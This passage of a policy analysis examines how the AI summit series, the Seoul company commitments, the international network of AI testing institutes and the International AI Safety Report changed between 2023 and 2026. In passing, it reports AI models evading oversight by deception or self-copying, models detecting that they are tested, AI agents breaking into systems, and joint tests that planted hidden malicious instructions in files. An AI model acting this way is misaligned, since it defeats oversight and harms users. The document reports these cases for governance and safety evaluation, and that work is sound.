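The EU's duties on AI models lasted partly because changing them takes a new law. No law or treaty protects the AI summits, international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The host government largely decides each summit's agenda. The summits have grown much larger, but the texts that governments endorse at them now contain almost nothing about severe risk, meaning the danger of mass harm from the most capable models.

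### From safety to impact

Britain named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or failed to control them. Four of the declaration's ten paragraphs deal mainly with frontier AI, and these include a plan to build shared evidence about the risks and to develop national policies and safety tests.

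South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU, meeting online, signed a declaration that linked safety with innovation and inclusivity. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, which appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry. The ministers described severe risks more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had, giving as examples models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

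China took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not a signatory. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not signatories either.

France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair and participants from over 100 countries. The final statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and help for developing countries. One paragraph of 69 words covers trust and safety. In it, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the promises companies had made there, but the only risk they mentioned was to the reliability of information. The thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul do not appear.

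That copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries. Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President J. D. Vance spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Britain renamed its AI safety institute three days after the summit closed.

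India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series open to the general public. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. By the end of the summit, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

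*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, found that the summit's declaration leaves out frontier AI and draws much of its language from old UN resolutions. It contrasts this with company leaders' statements that week. OpenAI's Sam Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and he called for an international body modelled on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

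| Summit | Countries behind the main text | US | UK | China | Severe risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 paragraphs mainly on frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 of 19 paragraphs mention severe risks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | 58, later 61 | No | No | Yes | None; one short paragraph on trust and safety |
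| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | 86 at the close | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; no mention of frontier AI |

Counting paragraphs is a crude measure, since the Seoul ministers gave severe risk a smaller share of their text but covered it in more detail. Both the share and the detail fell sharply in Paris.

### Why hosts could change the subject

A month or so before the Paris summit, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere tried to persuade governments to make the summit series more stable. In their memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The host also chose whom to invite. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main contributors, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, which makes the memo's praise for the early summits partly self-assessment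 and its list of weaknesses more persuasive.

The memo also makes a fair case for the loose arrangement. Hosts put their leaders' time and prestige into an event because they could shape it, and the leaders' involvement helped officials extract promises from other governments and companies. A fixed agenda might have made presidents and prime ministers less interested in coming.

Hosts also want the summits to attract investment. According to IAPS, India used its summit to announce more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the next summit, told a business audience in September 2026 that its most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

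The summits' main supporters are therefore the governments that want to host them, and these governments have kept the series going while many leaders lost interest in AI safety. They have also shifted its focus towards investment and showcasing the host country, much as one would expect if an institution's task drifts towards what its organised supporters want. In 2023 a British prime minister could win similar prestige by talking about catastrophe, but by 2025 doing so would probably have served a host less well.

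### The reforms that governments were offered

Velasco and colleagues set out several options for each part of the summits' design:

- **Hosting:** a fixed rotation, competing bids, turns by region, or joint hosts
- **Staff:** the host's own officials, a small team that stays on between summits, or an independent secretariat
- **Participants:** the host's choice, a fixed membership, a core group with guests, or every country
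- **Agenda:** the host alone, parallel groups on different subjects, three successive hosts together, or a steering committee
- **Timing:** a summit every year with working groups, one roughly every six months, or one every year with a smaller meeting in between

Their central recommendation was to split each summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with advanced AI and would bring together perhaps 15 countries and the EU, chosen for their AI industry, expertise or rules. The suggested members included the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the leading AI companies would also attend, possibly as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and cover whatever public benefits the host cared about, so that the host could showcase its priorities while the summit still addressed advanced AI.

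Under the memo's timetable, governments were to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months, and to settle the membership rules and handover procedures within a year. Nearly two years later they had adopted very little of this.

| | Recommended in early 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of host | Bids, rotating between regions, two years ahead | Governments volunteer; Geneva had 16 months' notice |
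| Staff | Small permanent team | None announced |
| Participants | Separate track for advanced AI | No such track announced |
| Agenda | Past, present and next hosts plan together | Some hosts cooperate in pairs, with no shared multi-year plan |
| Timing | Every year, with a technical meeting in between | 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva, with informal preparatory events |

Hosts help one another. Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting, India co-chaired the one in Paris before holding its own, and Switzerland prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). This cooperation passes on practical experience, but it did not keep severe risk on the agenda. The memo's plan for doing that was a committee of the core countries, which would have decided what the advanced AI track discussed. Such a committee would be hard to create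 now because it would exclude most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text. The American delegation also told the New Delhi summit that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

The lack of a meeting between summits has mattered more than seemed likely in early 2025. The gaps between summits have grown from under seven months to 16, and the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fell in the longest gap, so governments had no summit at which to discuss them for almost a year. Britain founded the summit series partly for such discussions, but Andy Burnham's proposals for international standards are due before the next G20 meeting instead.

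### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific result of any summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on the first day in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Mistral from France, G42 from the Gulf, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

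Signatories promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Those that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the Paris summit.

A company that defines its own limit can keep such a promise by setting the limit high. The governments' planned thresholds could have provided an outside standard, so their absence from the Paris statement is more serious than it looks. The summits also created no way to check whether companies or governments kept their promises. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found no system for tracking participants' promises from one summit to the next. Without an official register, outsiders cannot easily tell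 which companies published their frameworks on time, or which later tightened or loosened them.

The available assessments are unflattering. A year after the deadline, IAPS reported that several signatories had still not published a framework and that compliance with the promises on transparency and outside testing was uneven. The Oxford memo was more favorable and credited the early summits with giving safety teams inside companies more influence. That may well be true, but anyone outside those companies would have difficulty confirming it.

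At the New Delhi summit, AI developers made a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised information about how people use their products and to test models better in more languages and settings. Both are useful, especially in countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither would require a company to hold back a model. The earlier promises remained in place, but the new ones drew attention to different work, and a company could now present itself as a good summit participant without mentioning intolerable risk.

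The Seoul promises have fared better in law than at the summits. Velasco and colleagues noted that the EU's code of practice built on them, and California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks.

These laws cover only part of what companies agreed to in Seoul. California's law, for example, does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A signatory that is too small for the state laws and sells no model in Europe is still not accountable to any regulator. Even so, the history supports the prediction that agreements last when others build on them. Where legislators turned the promise into a legal duty, someone is now responsible for enforcing it. The remaining commitments depend on companies' goodwill and on outsiders checking what the companies publish.

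### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct began in the same year as the summits and is also voluntary, but unlike the summits, it has a reporting framework, in which companies disclose how they apply the code. The G7 developed the framework, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries with a large permanent staff, runs it. The OECD introduced the framework at the Paris summit, and by early 2026 work was under way on a second version.

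According to Brookings, researchers there and at the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed the companies' first answers and suggested improvements to the questions, and the second version would adopt some of their suggestions. The Seoul commitments have had no comparable official review. Brookings has an interest in presenting the framework as worth improving, but the revision suggests the framework is still in use. Work on it continued after June 2025, when G7 leaders issued a statement on AI without the word "safety". OECD officials could send out a questionnaire without a new decision from the leaders each year.

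A standing secretariat seems to have helped the process survive, but there is less reason to think it has made companies safer. Companies choose what to report, and the framework is designed for disclosure, so it does not require anyone to stop at a particular level of risk. A framework can also run smoothly for years on answers that contain little detail and come from companies that were already cautious.

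Giving the work to the OECD had a drawback too, because China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues warned that this could undermine trust if the organisation also ran the summits. The Seoul commitments had a Chinese signatory but no secretariat.

### Whether broader aims kept countries involved

Critics of the later summits disagree about what was lost. Alanoca and Okolo see a clear move from Paris to New Delhi "away from governance and safety toward innovation" and the promotion of national AI champions. Like Hickok and colleagues, they also object to the influence of large companies. Campaigners and researchers could speak at many sessions in New Delhi, but organisers kept civil society groups out on the day that heads of state and chief executives attended.

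Many of these critics want the summits to focus on human rights and on harms that people already suffer. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop at which groups from five regions all put human rights first. They wanted surveillance, the taking of data without consent and the energy use of data centres to receive attention alongside frontier risks. If such critics succeed, the summits will have a clearer purpose, but it may differ from their purpose in 2023.

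Defenders of the wider agenda usually argue that a forum devoted to catastrophe would have lost participants. Brookings attributes the wider agenda to the fact that much of the world wants to benefit from AI and fears being left out. The evidence for this defence is strongest for developing countries. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia were already at Bletchley, but the number of countries endorsing the main text has roughly tripled since then. A government with no frontier developers also has more reason to attend a meeting about access, skills and languages than one about catastrophe.

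China's record is mixed. It endorsed the Bletchley statement, which gave the most space to severe risk, did not sign in Seoul, and then signed the two broadest statements, in Paris and New Delhi. But its delegation to New Delhi was smaller than its delegation to Paris and made fewer announcements, perhaps because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. The summits' broader aims may have made it easier for China to sign without making it more engaged.

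The American record fits the defence worst. The United States endorsed both texts that dealt with severe risk, but of the two broad texts it refused the one in Paris and accepted the one in New Delhi. A change of president explains the refusal better than the choice of subject. Brookings suggests that the administration could accept the New Delhi text because the text emphasised voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance, which Trump's officials were unlikely to welcome.

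On balance, the defenders are right that the summits have more participants and public visibility than in 2023, but the critics are right that governments now use them mostly for purposes other than addressing catastrophic risk. The United States and China were once both willing to sign a text on that subject, at Bletchley, although it required little of either. The two-track design would have let governments continue that discussion in a smaller meeting while opening the rest of the summit to everyone. They never tried it, so nobody knows whether the major powers would have kept attending the smaller meeting.

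### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti has conceded that the budget is rather small. Sponsors may contribute, but the government promised that their money would not influence the agenda or the political results.

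The government chose two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It announced them weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the announcement contains nothing about severe risk or loss of control. That attack also doesn't fit well under "safe use", because it happened during testing. In July, Rösti had spoken for about 40 countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. The threats he listed were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

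The agenda can still change. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments, and preparatory events are running until the summit. The host sets the agenda, so Switzerland could add a closed session on advanced AI without amending any treaty. Getting the United States and China to send people with authority, which the session would need, is harder.

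Swiss officials have also been considering how to give the series more continuity without duplicating the UN's work. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation report, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Participants in the May workshop asked for a public register that lists a named owner and a deadline for every promise, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. These measures would cost little and would suit promises about severe risk as well as others.

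A register needs someone to maintain it after Switzerland's turn as host, and the next host is not settled. In February 2026 the UAE announced that it would co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 summit (Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). The Swiss president spoke of the same arrangement in New Delhi. But in April Hickok and colleagues described it as unconfirmed, and in May Swiss officials said only that the UAE and Japan were both interested in hosting future summits. The Swiss announcement in August did not mention a co-chair.

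## The network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report

The summits also produced two technical projects that continued with little public notice after the summits moved to other subjects. One is a network through which government institutes compare how they test AI. The other is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Neither is based on a treaty or has many supporters outside a small group of specialists, so both show how far those specialists can keep an institution going by themselves.

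### From safety to measurement

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, institutes and offices from ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

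The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members in its mission statement as technical organisations that help people understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". The members planned to work on four things: research into risks, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The statement gave the network no budget or staff of its own, and each of the four plans contained "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

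The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the change, uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and does not mention risk. It presents testing as a way to win public trust, which would help businesses adopt AI and create jobs. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* added an American purpose, to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

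The work changed less than this language, but it became narrower. In 2024, CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted that the institutes shared the problem of where to set the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul. The Paris summit passed without any thresholds, and the network's publications since then have dealt with how to measure what a model can do, not with how much danger is too much.

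### Three joint tests

The network's members have published results from three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 model around the time of the network's launch. The second tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate analyses for nine of the languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.

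The third dealt with AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. Britain led a strand on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singaporean strand. That strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

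Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people then checked the results. The testers calculated two measures:

- the pass rate, which is the share of all tasks that human annotators marked as a pass
- the discrepancy rate, which is the share of tasks on which a judge model and the human annotator disagreed, leaving out those the human could not assess

An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, so a model could not get a high score by refusing everything.

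The network cared more about methods than scores, and many of its lessons are practical. Few public tests existed for agents, so the members had to adapt some written for chatbots. They tried using a language model to imitate the agents' tools, but its answers varied from run to run, so they wrote the tools by hand. They also applied lessons from the second exercise, which had used only one judge model. All the tools in Singapore's strand were simulated and could not affect anything real. This made the tests less realistic, but after the break-ins of summer 2026 it looked like a sensible precaution.

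Seah and colleagues call the four models A, B, C and D. Withholding the names made the results easier to publish, but a customer or regulator cannot use the scores to question any particular developer.

The members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises and shows that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya began by annotating results. By the third exercise its staff were writing new fraud tasks (ten of the 79), and they co-wrote the report. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya would find it hard to repeat the tests if Singapore and Britain lost interest.

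### How active the United States still is

Sources conflict on the American role in the network. NIST says its own centre for testing AI models founded the network, and the centre hosted the San Diego meeting. British and American membership lists still include the United States, but it is not named as a participant in the second or third joint test. The other nine members took part in both.

The difference probably depends on the kind of work. The United States helps to write guidance but has not taken part in the shared tests since the first one. In San Diego the members discussed automated tests, and NIST reported that their preliminary consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts. The members had just completed their first full guide to best practice when they met again in Seoul in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions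 in AI measurement* (2026) says that it builds on existing publications, most notably a NIST guide.

The new guide is meant for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test that suits the question, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model, keep records and find errors. Singapore, Canada and France wrote companion papers on questions the members had left open in February. The French paper advises evaluators with little time or money to work out first what result would change somebody's decision. The British account mentions no American paper and does not list who attended. The US centre was losing its director around then, so its staff may have had little time for the network.

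This arrangement lets the American government take part with few obligations. Its methods spread to other countries, it can object to anything that looks like foreign regulation, and it does not have to endorse a joint finding about an American AI model.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it as the summit's host. The governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The writers decide what goes in, and they don't recommend policies. A government that "backs" the report has therefore nominated a panel member but has not committed itself to the conclusions.

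An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published an update on capabilities. A second update, on safeguards, followed within weeks. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out shortly before the New Delhi summit. A dash in the table marks a detail not given.

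| Publication | Date | Subject | Countries with a panel member | US member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition | January 2025 | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | 30 | Yes, from the Commerce Department |
| First update | October 2025 | Capabilities | 30 | – |
| Second update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 30 | – |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable models | 29 | No |

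The United States is the only country that left the panel between the two full editions. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one, and the Commerce Department gave no explanation. American officials may have disliked the content or just been avoiding international agreements, as they were in other fields that winter. China kept its panel member, as did countries with very different AI policies, among them France, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

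The American withdrawal did little practical damage to the International AI Safety Report. Researchers at American universities still helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, and the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, no longer backs that account.

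As the summits expanded to cover jobs, energy and development, the report's second edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on the dangers of frontier AI, including loss of control. Judged by whether it still does its original task, the report has lasted better than either the summits or the network. Its findings also give the network a reason to exist. Bengio and colleagues warned that testing models before release had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

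The report's main weakness is its dependence on Britain. The British government commissioned it and holds the copyright, and the British institute runs most of the secretariat. No separate budget for it seems to be public. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, supplied two of the secretariat's ten members for the first edition and five of 14 for the second, so the work is slightly less concentrated in Britain than it was. Both main British parties have supported the report, since a Conservative government commissioned it and Labour ministers wrote forewords to both full editions. Each edition also has a foreword signed by a minister from the country hosting or about to host the summit, which gives the host some credit for the result.

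As of early December 2026, neither Bengio nor the British government appears to have announced a third edition. Planning for the second began in February 2025, a year before it came out. On a similar timetable, planning for an edition for the Geneva summit in June 2027 would have needed to start by the summer of 2026. Work may have begun unannounced, but no government seems to have publicly promised to pay for it.

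### A UN panel with the same chair

Governments now have a second source of scientific advice. In 2024, an advisory board created by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a permanent scientific panel, Common Dreams reported. This led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights, culture and child safety. Days later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as two days of talks between governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to Brookings'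 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), all 193 UN members could take part, with the panel's findings as a starting point.

The panel and the Safety Report share a chair and make much the same central argument, that governments which wait for clear evidence about AI may act too late. The second edition of the Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to avoid repeating the panel's work. For now this division protects the report, because the panel can address the broad questions that most UN members care about while the report examines frontier models closely.

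A British minister looking for savings could instead say the Safety Report duplicates the UN panel's work, as Packard said of OTA, and the shared chair would make that argument easier. Replacing the report with the panel's work would probably mean less detail on severe risk, because the panel has to cover seven subjects and reports to nearly 200 governments, most of which have no frontier developer to question. But the panel has a UN mandate, while the Safety Report needs one country to keep paying for it.

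The panel will not easily bring the United States back. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, twenty countries and the EU asked the UN for a watchdog that could check whether AI rules were being followed. Neither the United States nor China joined them (Linford, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, 2026), and OpenAI was promoting an American-led alternative. If governments come to see the panel as the first step towards such a watchdog, the dispute could also affect the panel's scientific work.

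### What specialists can and cannot protect

The people who run these projects have good reasons to continue. Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, describes several in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). If institutes agree on how to test a model, developers don't have to meet different demands in each country, and they gain less by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Small institutes can also avoid repeating each other's work. These benefits grow as more institutes use the same methods, which is one of the conditions for lock-in that Pierson described. They help explain why the network kept meeting after its American founder had changed its priorities and both leading institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

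But the specialists mostly exchange information that is easy to share. Thurnherr sorted information by the harm a leak could do. She thought the British and American institutes should share testing standards, software and definitions of incidents by default. She thought detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities needed more care, and that results from unreleased models were too sensitive to share with the whole network, partly because developers might stop cooperating. The 2026 guide belongs to the safest category. For closer work, Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. In May and June 2026, its AI Security Institute announced an agreement with Australia and a joint statement with Germany. Such agreements suit sensitive material better, but they leave out members like Kenya that have the least capacity of their own.

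The network's constituency is weak because its members are mostly officials who cannot campaign against their own ministers, and because each institute could go on using the published methods if the network closed. The network has lasted mainly because it costs little and offends nobody. It seems to have played no part in ending the British institute's 17 days without new American models, and shared methods are of little use to an institute that has no model to test.

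Staying out of politics has helped keep rival countries involved, though not in the same project. The network includes the United States but has never included China. China is still involved in the Safety Report, but the United States no longer is, even though the report recommends no policies. A neutral tone may therefore be necessary for broad membership, but it was not enough to keep the United States involved.

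The drawback is that neither project can tell a government what to do when the evidence becomes alarming. After the summer's break-ins, the network's published plan was to write more guidance on testing agents. Bengio went further, speaking in his own name. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions", and urged the Council to act. The Safety Report could not have included that appeal without breaking the rule that has kept 29 governments on its panel.

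## Fading attention against other explanations

Governments made most of the changes to these institutions in 2025, when leaders worried less about AI risk than they had in 2023. That timing suggests that fading attention caused the changes. But Donald Trump also returned to office that year, AI companies were gaining money and influence, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors, and officials knew more about what AI models could do. Any of these might have caused some of the same changes even if leaders had stayed worried.

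### What each explanation predicts

If fading attention was the main cause, institutions should have declined at about the same time in different countries, whoever was in power. They should have suffered mostly from neglect, such as smaller budgets and unfilled posts, and recovered once attention returned. The four rival explanations make different predictions:

- A change of government should bring changes soon after the handover, mainly to things the previous leaders created.
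- Pressure from AI companies and investors should weaken binding rules even when attention is high, but spare bodies that companies find useful.
- Competition with China should turn an institution's work towards foreign models and national advantage, without necessarily shrinking it.
- Officials' learning should move effort towards dangers for which the evidence has grown, whichever party governs.

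The table compares the main changes with leaders' level of worry at the time.

| Date | Change | Leaders' worry about AI risk | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France turns against binding rules for general-purpose models | High | Company pressure |
| January 2025 | Trump ends the federal reporting duty | Low | Change of government |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Low | Several, including officials' learning |
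| June 2025 | The US renames its institute and changes part of its mission | Low | Change of government, competition with China |
| October 2025 | Britain plans a cut in its institute's budget | Low | Fading attention |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | Low | Pressure from many industries |
| June 2026 | The White House restricts the US centre's publications | Rising | None of the five |
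| September 2026 | Trump's "super intelligence" order leads to the US centre's third name | High | None of the five |

France is the clearest case of company pressure. Kraus points out that France changed its position a year before Trump's election, so Trump cannot explain the change. Fading attention can't explain the change either, because it came at the height of the first wave of alarm. Colorado's governor also changed his mind without a change of government. He signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

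Company pressure explains much less about the institutes. American industry groups supported the US centre in 2025, and OpenAI asked for a stronger one in 2026. In Britain, the renaming disappointed the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. Bhatti argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, instead of "doubling down" on narrow risks.

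### Britain in February 2025

SC Magazine UK attributed the British institute's new name to the change of government. The timing makes this doubtful, because Labour had been in office for seven months when the name changed, and in November 2024 it was still planning to give the institute more independence.

Trump's return is a closer match for the renaming, which came 25 days after his inauguration and three days after the Paris summit. At the summit, Vice-President Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than safety. Fortune (2025) described Britain's refusal to sign the summit statement as more surprising than America's. British ministers may have wanted to stay close to the new administration, but they gave other reasons.

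Kyle (2025) set out those reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. Other programmes in his department were already dealing with bias. He also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. His letter fits the view that officials had learned from the evidence, and the hacking abilities the institute measured in 2026 supported his judgement.

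Ten days earlier, however, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle had said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, had said it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, the government didn't need new evidence to justify the new name. Learning from new evidence therefore probably explains the new team on criminal misuse better than it explains the word "security" in the name.

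The institute's budget is the best evidence for the fading-attention explanation. Ministers planned a 9% cut while AI risk was a low priority, then promised an extra £120 million after the incidents of summer 2026. Labour governed throughout, so a change of party cannot explain either decision. But the prime minister changed, which may have contributed to the increase.

### The United States under one president

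The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first American renaming as a change made "under the direction of President Trump". Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported, although the institute's standards had been voluntary.

Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Kraus reports that in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Such hostility is different from a loss of interest. An administration that had stopped caring would have had little reason to rewrite the institute's mission, or later to ask Congress to nearly double its budget.

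Competition with China helps explain the new mission. The pressure began before Trump took office, with a congressional commission recommending in autumn 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that could outperform the best human minds. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model caused a record loss in the market value of Nvidia, the American chipmaker. The institute's new duty to evaluate foreign models fits this explanation. So does the fact that the centre kept publishing reports on Chinese models after the White House restricted its reports in 2026.

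China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in an annual essay contest, interprets the new names the same way. It argues that "safety" implies a danger countries share, while "security" implies an advantage over others. This distinction is too simple for Britain, where ministers used "security" to cover fraud and child abuse, and the institute kept studying loss of control.

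The events of 2026 are the hardest to explain by fading attention. Growing worry about AI at first seemed to help the US centre. Axios reported that the centre announced new testing agreements in May, a day after news that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

A month later, Trump's June order on advanced AI did not mention the centre, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA as having the central role instead. Gizmodo called the dispute a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models.

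The same president was in office before and after the order, and at least one leading AI company wanted a stronger centre. Officials may have learned that hacking was the most urgent danger and that the NSA knew most about it, but this would not explain why they left the centre out altogether. The struggle for control among more powerful offices explains their decision better.

The centre's third name also came at a time of high attention. Trump signed the order behind it after meeting technology executives at the White House (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's judgement that he wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

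Fading attention therefore explains the British budget cut well but not the main American changes, though it probably made those changes easier. In February 2025, the policy researcher Anton Leicht noted how little Democrats were doing to protect the US institute. A president who wanted to change it for other reasons had few objections to overcome. But attention was low in the same year that a new administration took office, so the American evidence cannot fully separate their effects.

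### Separate causes with a common direction

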